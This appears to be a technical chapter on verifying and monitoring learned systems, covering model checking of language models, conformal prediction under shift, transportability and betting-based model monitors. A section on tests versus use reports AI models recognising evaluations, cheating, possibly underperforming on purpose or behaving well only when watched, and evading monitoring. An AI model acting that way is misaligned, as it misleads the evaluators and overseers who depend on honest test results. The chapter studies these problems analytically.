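*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) builds a formal model that covers far less but is proven to agree with the network. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Spieker and colleagues turn these probabilities into a Markov chain whose states are whole texts. Each state contains the entire past, so the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current state.

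The chain would be enormous if it included every continuation. The method therefore drops tokens with a probability below 0.5% and paths with a probability below one in 10,000, and stops after 20 tokens. It adds up the dropped probability, q. For any property φ of finished texts, such as "the steps are in the right order", the network's true probability then satisfies

$$P_{\text{chain}}(\varphi) \le P_{\text{network}}(\varphi) \le P_{\text{chain}}(\varphi) + q.$$

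The lower limit holds because every path in the chain is also a path in the network, with the same probability. The upper limit covers the case where all the dropped texts have the property.

Suppose a network that plans how to manufacture a part starts with casting 90% of the time and with forging 9% of the time, and the chain drops the other 1%. After casting, 95% of the probability leads to correctly ordered plans, 3% to wrongly ordered ones and 2% to paths too unlikely to keep. After forging, every plan is correctly ordered. In the chain, correctly ordered plans then have a total probability of 94.5% and wrongly ordered ones 2.7%. The dropped paths make up the remaining 2.8%, which is q. The network's true probability of a wrongly ordered plan is therefore between 2.7% and 5.5%.

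Spieker and colleagues applied the method to a small network of this kind, with only 7,840 possible parts. After training on 15% of them, the network produced the right plan for every part in the test set when it always chose the most likely token. But on average 9.3% of its probability went to paths that the chain had dropped, so sampling tokens at random will sometimes produce one of those paths. After training on 70% of the parts, the average was 2.6%.

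None of the plans that remained in the chain for this last version broke the rule that shaping comes before finishing. Spieker and colleagues warn that this does not prove the network never breaks it. Their theorem allows the average probability of a wrongly ordered plan to be as high as 2.6%.

Each bound covers one input, one network and one way of choosing tokens. It comes from the network's actual probabilities for that input, so it needs no test runs, but it does not cover parts that nobody has analysed. It also depends on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. For the well-trained versions, at least 97% of parts had a guaranteed chance of 90% or more of a correctly ordered plan at temperatures up to 1.0, but this share dropped sharply at 1.3. The theorem cannot show whether the ordering rule is a good one.

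The bounds are much weaker for longer and more varied outputs. A second network, with 87 million parameters, wrote chemical formulas from 200 short prompts. For the 90 prompts where the chain contained at least one valid molecule, finished formulas had an average total probability of 24.8%, and valid molecules made up 8.4 percentage points of that. Spieker and colleagues note that about two thirds of the finished formulas, by probability, were invalid. But the remaining 75.2% of the probability lies outside the finished formulas, so the total for valid molecules could be as high as about 84%.

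Current language models write far longer texts. Even if a network gave its preferred token a 99% probability every time, a 1,000-token answer made up of those tokens would have a probability of about 0.004%, and the method would drop it. Nearly all the probability would then be in q, and the bounds would run from almost zero to almost one. The method has another problem with agents, because their input includes replies from websites and other programs, which the network's probabilities do not describe.

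### Whether tests resemble use

Latent factor models and time horizons apply much more widely, but they rely on the language model behaving in use as it does in tests. Figures OpenAI has published from its own research work help to check this. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The illustrative curve with a 12-hour horizon predicts about 70% and 60% for tasks of these lengths.

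Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The figures are evidence against reading a horizon as a forecast for office work, though METR itself rejects that reading. METR measures tasks by the hours a capable newcomer would need, and someone who already knows the project would need less time. If one hour for an OpenAI researcher corresponded to between five and six hours on METR's scale, the illustrative curve would match both of OpenAI's figures. But that conversion is a guess, and it could not explain why success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved.

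These differences could arise simply because the tasks differ. A language model might also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. METR had access to the text in which GPT-5.6 Sol reasons before answering, and "observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". This observation does not include a rate or establish that the model would have acted differently in use. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated fairly openly, which is hard to reconcile with a general effort to look good in tests.

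Evaluation awareness is hard to measure. A researcher can ask a language model to sort records into tests and real use, but a model that can do this when asked may not do it unprompted. Counting remarks such as "this looks like a test" misses any recognition that the model does not put into words. The most relevant experiment is to make the same task look more or less like a test and compare the model's behaviour, but making the task more realistic may also make it harder.

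A language model's awareness of being tested matters more for some formal models than for others. Recognising a mathematics test does not help a language model solve the problems, so a high score is still evidence of ability unless the answers have leaked. A low score is less informative, because the language model could deliberately underperform. Measured rates of harmful behaviour are the least reliable, because recognising a test may be enough for a language model to behave well during it. Leaving out one benchmark at a time cannot reveal this problem, because the omitted benchmark is also a test.

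A network's token probabilities depend only on its input, so it can respond differently to a test only if the input contains a clue that it is one, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy folder. The bounds from Spieker and colleagues' chain therefore hold for the prompt they analysed, whether or not the network recognises it as a test. When a test is a single prompt, researchers can avoid these clues by reusing one that a real user wrote. This is harder with an agent, because the files and websites it works with must also behave as real ones would.

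A fall in detected cheating would also be ambiguous, because a new language model might have stopped cheating or might have learned to hide it. For this reason, METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies. OpenAI extensively monitored its own staff's use of the model and found several incidents this way. METR regards this monitoring as a good sign, but adds that ordinary tests before release cannot establish whether a model is merely getting better at evading such monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

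## Assessing a model when conditions change

An airline that has tested an interval model of TaxiNet at noon may want to use the network at dusk. An alarm could warn the pilot during a run, but the airline must first decide whether to allow the run. With no data from dusk, it can only assume a limit on how much dusk differs from noon. Photographs taken at dusk may show that the difference is harmless, even if nobody measured the aircraft's position. If the airline knows what causes the network's mistakes, it may be able to recalculate its noon results for dusk. If it can measure the aircraft's true position at dusk, it can retest the model under those conditions.

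### Bounding the shift

Total variation distance can compare two conditions just as it compares a model with a system. If no event's probability differs by more than e between noon and dusk, every event A satisfies

$$P_{\text{dusk}}(A) \ge P_{\text{noon}}(A) - e.$$

If the network's error stays within some margin 95% of the time at noon, and e is 0.129, the error stays within that margin at least 82.1% of the time at dusk. The inequality holds however dusk differs from noon, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which the whole shift makes large errors more common.

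The 95% can come from conformal prediction, a method that turns recorded errors into a margin for the next one. A team measures the network's error on K images, sorts the errors by size, and takes as its margin C the error with rank

$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where δ is the permitted chance of exceeding the margin. With 1,000 images and δ = 5%, C is the 951st smallest error. If the next image is an independent draw from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks, so it is at most C with a probability of at least 95%. Lützow and colleagues' guarantee for new runs uses much the same reasoning. The team needs no theory of how the network works, but it does need at least 19 images, because with fewer the rank is higher than K and the margin is infinite.

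In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) checked the method on a simulated robot that finds two locations with noisy sensors. They repeated the experiment 500 times with calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 samples. The sensor errors stayed within the 95% margin in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the repetitions. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from a single set can be somewhat higher or lower. By the formula they give, it typically varies by about two percentage points with 100 samples and 0.7 with 1,000.

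*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) concerns when to stop an optimisation program, but its theorem on shifts is useful here too. On average, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance, as above. For one particular calibration set of c samples, the theorem subtracts a further

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2c}},$$

where δ′ is the chance of having drawn a misleading set. With 1,000 samples and δ′ = 5%, this costs another 4.3 percentage points, so the 82.1% becomes about 77.8%.

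*Robust Validation* (2020) introduced robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the margin in advance so that coverage is still 95% after the shift. If the team measures the shift by total variation distance, it aims for 95% plus e at noon. If e is 0.03, it uses the 981st smallest of 1,000 errors instead of the 951st. If e is 0.05 or more, the target reaches 100% and no finite margin is enough. A team that thinks e could be 0.129 therefore can't guarantee more than 87.1% coverage at dusk, no matter how many noon images it collects.

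Total variation distance can also exaggerate a small change. Suppose every error at noon is below 2 centimetres, and a loose camera mount then adds 3 centimetres to each. The old and new errors have no values in common, so the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) avoids this by using two numbers. The first limits how far every error may move, and the team adds it to the margin without losing coverage. The second limits the share of errors that may change by an unlimited amount, and it reduces coverage in the same way as e. For the loose mount, the team adds 3 centimetres to the margin and keeps its 95% coverage.

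### Why e is hard to know

A limit e on total variation distance must hold for every possible event, including those nobody has thought of. Data can easily show that e is too small. TaxiNet's accuracy on headings differed by about 37 percentage points between bright and dark images, so the distance between them is probably at least about 0.37. But a team that checks ten events and finds no difference has not shown that the distance is small. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the distance "impractical" without the two probability densities, and proposes other limits on the loss of coverage.

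The distance also depends on what the team compares. Photographs taken at noon are easy to tell from those taken at night, so the distance between the two sets is close to 1. The distance between the network's errors can never be larger than the distance between the situations that produce them, and it may be much smaller, because the colour of the sky may not affect the network's output. However, the team needs the aircraft's true position at dusk to measure errors at dusk. With that information, it could count directly how often the errors exceed the margin, without needing e.

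Lindemann and colleagues suggest either estimating e from data or choosing it to add a safety margin. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) similarly assumes that real runs of a machine lie within a chosen distance of the simulated ones. *Robust Validation* derives a value from the existing data, based on how far coverage could fall within subsets of a given size. This is a sensible way to learn how sensitive the margin is, but if all the data were collected at noon, the subsets can't show how coverage changes at other times of day.

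It is more honest to use the bound to report the largest shift under which the claim still holds. If a margin covers 99% of errors at noon and the airline needs 90%, the claim holds for any e up to 0.09. People who know the airport can then discuss whether dusk is likely to differ from noon by more than that, although few of them will have an intuition for total variation distance.

### Testing whether a shift is harmless

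It is cheap to photograph a taxiway all evening, but expensive to survey the aircraft's position for every photograph. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study what a learner can conclude from labelled data in the old condition and unlabelled data in the new one. Their procedure either rejects the new condition or accepts it and returns a classifier. It must meet two requirements, each with high probability:

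- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the classifier is wrong in at most a share ε of cases in the new condition.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs have the same distribution in both conditions, it accepts.

Without the second requirement, a procedure that rejected everything would qualify. A qualifying procedure may accept a new condition that looks very different, as long as the difference is harmless.

This is possible, for example, with a simplified braking network that detects a parked car whenever the car is closer than some fixed distance. In tests, the network detected every car up to 29.9 metres away and missed every car beyond 30.1 metres, so a formal model that puts the limit at 30 metres can be wrong only between those two distances. Klivans and colleagues call this range the disagreement region. On a new road, a LiDAR sensor records the distance to each parked car, but nobody records which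 cars the network detected. If 0.4% of the distances fall in the disagreement region, the model is wrong about at most 0.4% of those cars. This is true even if cars on the new road are usually much closer than in the tests, which could put the total variation distance near 1. If 20% of the distances fall in the region, the procedure should reject.

With many inputs, the disagreement region is harder to use. Another of their tests compares moments, which are averages of the inputs and of products of a few inputs, such as brightness times contrast. If the moments differ noticeably between the conditions, the procedure rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, a polynomial that approximates the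 right answers well in the old condition therefore also does so in the new one. The proof requires polynomials that closely bound the true rule from above and below.

The known fast procedures cover simple rules, including small decision trees and rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. They also assume that the old inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. For some other families of rules, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such procedure needs time exponential in the number of inputs, far more than learning without a shift. These methods can't handle an image with 393,000 numbers, but they might handle a formal model that uses only distance and visibility.

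The more serious limitation is that the rule may change. Suppose fog reduces the braking network's detection distance from 30 metres to 20. The model is now wrong about every car between those distances, but the LiDAR readings may look the same as before. Klivans and colleagues account for this with λ, the smallest total of old and new error rates that any single permitted rule can achieve. If a quarter of the cars are between 20 and 30 metres away in both conditions, λ is 25%. The guaranteed error rate rises from ε to ε plus a multiple of λ, and they prove that no procedure can avoid this dependence on λ. The team can't measure λ without finding out which cars the network detected in fog.

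*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates changes in inputs from changes in the outcomes for a given input. It estimates the first from unlabelled data and assumes a limit only on the second. That assumption is still untested, but it is narrower than assuming a limit on the whole shift.

### Assuming which mechanisms stay the same

Doctors face a similar problem when the only trial of a treatment took place in another city. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. Here are some invented numbers. The treatment cures 80% of younger patients and 50% of older ones. In Los Angeles 70% of people are younger, so the overall cure rate is 71%. In New York only 40% are younger. If the treatment works equally well on people of the same age in both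 cities, the New York rate is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here do(x) means giving everyone the treatment, y is a cure, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The result is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%, or 62%, and nobody has to run a trial in New York. Pearl and Bareinboim call a result transportable if one can calculate it for the new population from the old experiment and observations of both populations.

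The same calculation can be wrong for a different variable. Suppose neither city's records include age, but both include language skills, which vary with age and have no effect on the treatment. If the two cities have the same mix of ages, and New Yorkers have different skills only because they learn languages earlier in life, the cure rate in New York would be 71%, and adjusting it for language skills would make it wrong. The 71% does need adjusting if New Yorkers have different skills because they are older. The recorded data could be the same in both cases, so no statistical test can decide between them, and deciding whether to adjust requires knowing why the cities differ.

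Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram to record how two populations may differ. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a marker points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a procedure that takes such a diagram and either returns a formula for carrying an experimental result from the old population to the new one or shows that no such formula exists. If every variable has a marker, all the evidence must come from the new population.

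The formula applies to TaxiNet if z is visibility. If the network misreads 2% of photographs in clear air and 10% in haze, its overall error rate should be 2.8% at an airport with haze 10% of the time and 5.2% at one with haze 40% of the time. Engineers have an advantage over doctors because both airports can run identical copies of the network, so that mechanism certainly stays the same. But the 10% error rate in haze also depends on the camera, the lights and the paint on the taxiway. If the second airport's centre line is badly worn, 5.2% may be much too low. The problem with language skills can also arise. If the second airport's weather station merely reports thinner mist as "haze", visibility may be the same at both airports, in which case the right forecast is still 2.8%.

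Choosing the weights takes more care if the system itself affects z. How often an aircraft is far from the centre line depends on how it steers, so a team that installs a new controller can't weight the network's error rates by the positions recorded under the old one. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point about a drug that changes cholesterol levels, where the calculation must use the levels that result from the treatment in the new population.

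Weighted conformal prediction, as Lindemann and colleagues describe it, makes the similar assumption that the mix of inputs may change but the outcomes for each input do not. Each recorded error is weighted by how much more or less common its input is in the new condition. For the second airport, errors in haze would count four times as much as before and errors in clear air two thirds as much. If the assumption is right, this avoids the very wide margins that come from guarding against every shift of a given size.

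Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. That criticism is useful because an explicit assumption can be checked. For example, an airline that has written down "the paint is equally visible at both airports" can send someone to inspect the paint.

### Testing the model again with new data

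Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine a proof about an interval model with a test of the model in the new environment. They build the model much as Cleaveland and colleagues did, with a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate in each bin of states, but without the extra widening. If the vehicle could move from one bin to several others, the model allows all of those moves. PRISM then calculates the lowest probability of success under the model, which they write as 1 − β.

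The validation step estimates how likely it is that the new environment's true probabilities lie inside the old intervals. Peper and colleagues represent their belief about these probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of numbers that add up to one. For each state it has one parameter for each possible estimate. All the parameters start at 1, which makes every list equally likely, and each new observation adds 1 to the parameter of the estimate that occurred. If estimate i occurred n_i times in state s, the validity confidence for that state is

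$$1-\gamma_s = \Pr\big(a_i \le p_i \le b_i \text{ for every } i\big), \qquad p \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1+n_1, \ldots, 1+n_k),$$

where a_i and b_i are the ends of the model's interval. A computer estimates this by drawing many lists from the distribution and counting the share that lies inside all the intervals.

In a state where the network can only be right or wrong, a model might allow a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 of being right. Before any new data, the validity confidence is 10%, the width of that interval. If the network is right in 90 of 100 photographs at dusk, the confidence rises to 89%. If it is right in only 70, the confidence falls below one in 10,000. With only five photographs, all read correctly, it is 36%. A low value can therefore mean either that the model is wrong or that there are too few data. The update also treats the photographs as independent, so a hundred from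 one slow approach would make the belief look much firmer than it should.

### Combining validity and safety

Let 1 − γ be the probability that the whole new system lies inside the model. Every system inside the model succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. If the system lies outside, its probability of success could be as low as zero. The overall probability of success is therefore at least

$$(1-\gamma)(1-\beta).$$

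Peper and colleagues instead state their guarantee in two parts: with confidence 1 − γ, the probability of success is at least 1 − β. The product of 1 − γ and 1 − β follows from this. The confidence level used to build the model affects the width of the intervals but is not a factor in the product, because the intervals are tested directly on new data.

The two-layer form is more informative because it separates two risks that an airline would want to distinguish. Suppose the product is 90%. If the model is certainly valid and β is 10%, about one run in ten may fail. If β is zero and γ is 10%, there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong at dusk, in which case every run in the fleet might fail.

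As with the sets in the lane-keeping model, wider intervals are easier to defend but allow worse behaviour in the proof. To continue the example, suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway only if the network misreads two successive photographs, and that its errors are independent. After 90 correct readings in 100, three possible models give these results:

| Allowed probability of a correct reading | Validity confidence | Lowest probability of safety | Product |
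|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 89.5% | 97.75% | 87.5% |
| 0.80 to 1 | 99.5% | 96% | 95.5% |
| 0.50 to 1 | nearly 100% | 75% | 75% |

Wider intervals make the model more likely to be valid but weaken its safety guarantee, so the widest model is almost certainly valid but guarantees little. The middle one has the highest product of guaranteed safety and probability of being valid. The dusk data count as a held-out test only if the team chooses the intervals before seeing those data.

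Peper and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the confidence level of the original intervals. Bin size also mattered. In one comparison, dividing the space into squares one unit wide gave a safety bound of 3.6% and a validity confidence of 0.46, while squares half a unit wide gave a safety bound of 99.98% and a validity confidence of 0.41. The paper reports lower safety bounds for half-unit squares elsewhere, so this comparison may have used an easier starting point. Large squares lower the safety bound because the model must treat every position in a square alike, and so allows many movements the real system would never make.

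### The goal-reaching experiment

In their main test, a simulated agent starts in one corner of a 12-by-12 area and must come within two units of a target at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The agent receives its own position and an estimate of the target's position, with random errors that shrink as it gets closer. The team divided the area into 576 squares and recorded 200 estimates in each. At 95% confidence, the interval model built from these estimates guaranteed a 69% probability of success from the starting corner and 84% from (7.5, 7.5).

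The team then collected 1,000 runs in each of several environments. In four of them nothing had changed, all the runs succeeded, and the validity confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten others, a constant offset of 2.45 to 3.00 shifted the estimates. The success rate was 50.5% with the smallest offset and 2.5% with the largest, and the validity confidence was zero in all ten. Any threshold between zero and 0.65 would have separated the two groups.

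This test is less demanding than it appears, because the team left out every offset between zero and 2.45. It had labelled an environment as outside the model only if the measured range of success rates did not overlap the range that the model allowed, which was 58% to 100%. A success rate of 80% would fall inside that range, but it would not prove that the model described the environment correctly, because different mistakes can produce the same success rate. The team could not label such cases either way, so it excluded them. The remaining shifts were so large that counting successful runs would have exposed them. The experiment provides no evidence about how the method handles smaller shifts, which are the ones an operator most needs help with.

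The team could test smaller shifts without relying on success rates. In a simulation the team controls the errors, so it could calculate the true probability of each estimate and check whether that probability lies inside the model's interval. This would label every offset correctly, at least for the perception part of the model.

The second experiment used a vision network to estimate the position of a car that must climb a hill. The model guaranteed success with a probability of 99.91% from two states, and in both the car was on its way up at close to full speed. The experiment shows that the method can handle a real vision network, but it does not test the method under a shift, because the validation runs had the same amount of image noise as the training data.

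### A median over states

The reported confidences of 0.65 to 0.78 are medians over the states, so they are not values of 1 − γ in the sense that the guarantee requires. The theorem requires the whole system to lie inside the model, but a median of 0.78 would stay the same if the confidence in nearly half of the states were zero, and a vehicle might pass through one of those states on every run. Multiplying the medians by the model's safety bound of 58% gives 38% to 45%, but these figures are not guarantees.

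Peper and colleagues chose the median because some states have very few observations, and one such state can pull the minimum close to zero even if the model is right. This is a good reason to use the median as a warning score, and it worked as one in the experiment. Even the minimum, which they describe as the conservative alternative, is too high as an estimate of the probability that all the states conform. That probability can't be greater than the probability that the worst state conforms, and is usually much lower. Since they update each state separately, the probability that all conform is the product of the separate confidences. Ten states at 78% each would give about 8%. For 90% confidence in all 576 states, each would need about 99.98%.

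One of their suggestions for future work is to concentrate validation on the states that matter most to the proof. A team could go further and choose, say, the 50 states that the aircraft normally passes through, then verify the model again with every other state counted as a failure. The safety bound would be somewhat lower, but it would no longer depend on how the network behaves in the other 526. Each of the 50 would need a confidence of about 99.8% for 90% overall. That is still demanding, but the team could focus its survey work at dusk on the places where the aircraft will be.

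## Monitoring a model's validity during use

Suppose the airline's new data show that the interval model holds at dusk, and the airline starts using TaxiNet in the evenings. A month later, the model could stop holding because a mechanic knocks the camera or rain leaves the taxiway shiny. A model monitor checks a system during use and raises an alarm when the system's behaviour contradicts the model. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for this because the monitor has to run for months and should hardly ever raise an alarm if the model is right.

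### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

A significance test at the 5% level rejects a correct model 5% of the time if the team fixes the sample size in advance and tests only once. If the team instead repeats a standard test of an average at ten evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 19%. That chance rises to about 37% with a hundred tests, and if testing continues indefinitely, a false rejection is certain.

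Statisticians have known since at least the 1940s that testing repeatedly as data arrive raises the chance of a false alarm, and one of them called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion". But it remains common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. A monitor that runs a significance test after every photograph makes the same kind of check thousands of times a day. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the tests is a poor remedy, because the number of tests has no limit and later ones would need ever stricter thresholds.

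### Betting against the model

Testing by betting avoids this problem. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each step it sets a payoff e(x) for every possible outcome x and stakes all its wealth. If x occurs, the new wealth is e(x) times the old. The bet is fair if no distribution p that the model allows makes it profitable on average:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,e(x) \le 1.$$

The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that if the model is right,

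$$\Pr(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 20. Since no bet is profitable on average, its average final wealth is at most 1. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, those runs alone would push the average above 1. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the everyday example that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

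Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, apply this to interval models. In their example, an agent moves along a row of cells. According to the model, each move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips the other way. The monitor's bet pays 1.1 if the move succeeds and 0.4 if it fails. The most favourable case for the monitor is a success rate of 0.85, where the average payoff is

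$$0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995,$$

so the bet is fair. The success rate may even change from step to step, as long as it stays within the interval.

Now suppose that wind raises the true success rate to 0.95. Wealth is a product of payoffs, so its logarithm is a sum, and the average growth of that sum determines how fast wealth rises:

$$0.95 \ln 1.1 + 0.05 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.045.$$

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so at this average rate the alarm takes about 67 steps. A single failure cancels the gains from almost ten successes, and even with no failures the alarm takes 32 steps.

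A bolder bet that pays 1/0.85 on success and nothing on failure is also fair. At a success rate of 0.95, its average payoff is about 1.12, higher than the cautious bet's. But the first failure reduces the wealth to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm".

### Three ways to choose the bets

The best bet depends on the true probabilities, which the monitor must estimate while running. Kurečka and colleagues compare three designs in a 13-cell version of the example. Wind blows to the right, so moves right succeed 95% of the time and moves left only 55%. The model still allows success probabilities from 65% to 85% in both directions. The agent tries to move left nine times out of ten.

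One design separately estimates the probability of every move from every cell and bets as if the estimates were correct. Given enough data, it will find the best bets, but it has to estimate the wind's effect anew in each cell.

Another design pools the evidence from every step into a single score. The monitor in *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) scores each of the model's predictions against what happened next. It reports a range for the average score that is correct at all times with high probability, but it raises no alarm. Kurečka and colleagues turned the score into bets and adapted them to interval models. Pooling lets evidence accumulate quickly, but the score does not record which way the agent moved.

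The mixture of linear monitors, the paper's own design, lies between the two. The team chooses features of each outcome, such as the probability the model gives it or its position on the line. A list of weights determines how strongly a bet favours outcomes with those features. The monitor draws 300 such lists at random, gives each an equal share of the starting wealth and adds up what they earn. If only one list earned anything, it would have to multiply its share by 6,000 for the total to reach 20 times the starting wealth. At a growth of 0.045 a step, this would take about 194 steps, instead of the 67 needed if that list held all the wealth. The delay is acceptable because the right bet isn't known in advance.

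| Monitor | Average steps to the alarm |
|---|---|
| Already knows the true probabilities | 130 |
| Mixture, using positions | 350 |
| Single score | 1,200 |
| Each transition separately | 2,100 |

Each design can miss errors. The transition monitor may not collect enough data in time if the agent seldom returns to the same state. The score monitor can miss errors that cancel out. If the agent tries each direction half the time, the success rates of 95% and 55% average 75%, as the model predicts, so the score monitor will never detect the wind. The mixture can miss any error that its features do not describe. For example, a monitor for TaxiNet that ignores the previous photograph could overlook mistakes that come in runs if the overall error rate matches the model's prediction.

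The main experiments covered 925 cases in 23 environments (18 standard Markov chains and five grids with wind). In most cases the team altered the model's probabilities, for example by swapping the most and least likely outcomes. It then ran the monitors on 300 recordings per case, each 10,000 steps long. In all 148 cases where the model was right, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The team measured missed errors on the 210,221 recordings in which a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm. The mixture missed 5.0% of these, the score monitor 15.8% and the transition monitor 21.5%. On the grids, a mixture with positions as features detected nearly twice as many errors as one with only the model's predicted probabilities.

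These results favour the mixture, although Kurečka and colleagues had to adapt the rival monitors themselves. In every case, the model was either right or wrong from the first step, so the experiments don't show how quickly the monitors detect a later change.

### ModelPlex

Some models allow or forbid outcomes without assigning them probabilities. A single forbidden outcome refutes such a model, so a monitor does not need to accumulate evidence over many outcomes. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives this kind of monitor from a verified model, together with a proof that the monitor checks the right conditions.

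Their running example is a water tank whose controller adjusts the flow at least once every ε seconds. If the level is x and the tank holds m, the model allows any inflow f up to

$$f \le \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon},$$

because even at that rate the tank can't overflow before the controller acts again. Take a tank that holds 100 litres and now contains 95, with ten seconds between decisions. The limit is then 0.5 litres a second. If a neural network in charge of the valve asks for 0.8, the monitor rejects the command before the valve moves and switches to a verified fallback, such as closing the inlet. The network can be as complicated as its designers like, because the monitor checks only its commands.

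The monitor also checks the physics. If the network chooses 0.4 litres a second, the tank should contain 99 litres after ten seconds. If the sensor shows 99.8, the model does not describe this tank, even though nothing has overflowed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to rules for self-driving cars, explains that a passed check means the model can get from the old measured state to the new one. Since every state the model can reach is safe, the new state is safe too.

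This is a stronger result than a betting monitor can give, but it covers only the present run up to the latest measurement. It also requires accurate measurements. A real sensor would almost never show exactly 99 litres, so the model needs some tolerance for noise, and a wide tolerance can let a small leak go undetected.

### Combining evidence from separate conditions

An airline might run one betting monitor at noon and another at dusk, and want a single verdict on whether the model holds in both. It can multiply the two wealths or average them:

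| Wealth at noon | Wealth at dusk | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 50 |

Multiplying works well when the model is slightly wrong in every condition. In the top row, neither monitor has reached 20 alone, but their product has. Averaging works better when the model fails in only one condition. The noon value of 0.01 in the bottom row is normal, because bets against a correct model tend to lose, but multiplying by it cancels the strong evidence from dusk. The airline must choose the method before it sees the results, because picking whichever one gives an alarm would cause more false alarms.

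According to Ramdas and colleagues, multiplying the results is valid if they are independent, or if each new bet is still fair given everything that happened before. A monitor that carries its wealth from noon into dusk meets the second condition if the model's intervals are meant to hold at every step, whatever has happened so far.

Multiplying the wealth of two monitors is not valid when both watch the same taxi run. If the model is right, a monitor can have up to a 20% chance of reaching a wealth of 5. Two identical monitors would reach it together, so their product would be 25 in up to 20% of runs, more than the 4% allowed for a wealth of 25.

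Averaging is valid no matter how the results depend on each other, provided that the team fixes the weights in advance. However, a single monitor among 20 would have to reach 400 to cause an alarm alone. The monitors may also keep running and use different information, for example if one of them has only part of the data. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) shows that a plain average can then fail to guarantee protection against false alarms at all times. The paper proposes reducing the wealth of the monitor with less information before averaging, which loses a modest amount of evidence.

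### What the absence of an alarm shows

Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm, but not the probability of missing a real failure of the model. A monitor whose bets always return exactly the amount staked satisfies the inequality but never raises an alarm. The absence of an alarm therefore supports the model only if the monitor would probably have raised one had the model been wrong, which is Mayo's severity requirement.

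In the example with the interval from 0.65 to 0.85, even the best possible bet takes a long time to expose a small error:

| True success rate | Steps to the alarm at average growth |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.90 | 275 |
| 0.88 | 800 |
| 0.86 | 7,500 |

A monitor may never detect a model's error if its bet is poorly suited to that error. With the bet that pays 1.1 or 0.4, the chance of an alarm within 200 steps is at least 95% if the true success rate is 0.95, so 200 steps without an alarm are good evidence against that rate. But if the true rate is 0.88, the chance that this bet ever causes an alarm is below 20%. The average payoff is still slightly above 1, but the logarithm of the wealth falls on average. The wealth therefore usually shrinks towards zero, as it does when the model is right, so low wealth is not evidence for the model.

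The experiments by Kurečka and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their counts imply that even the monitor given the true probabilities raised no alarm in about a tenth of the recordings where the model was wrong.

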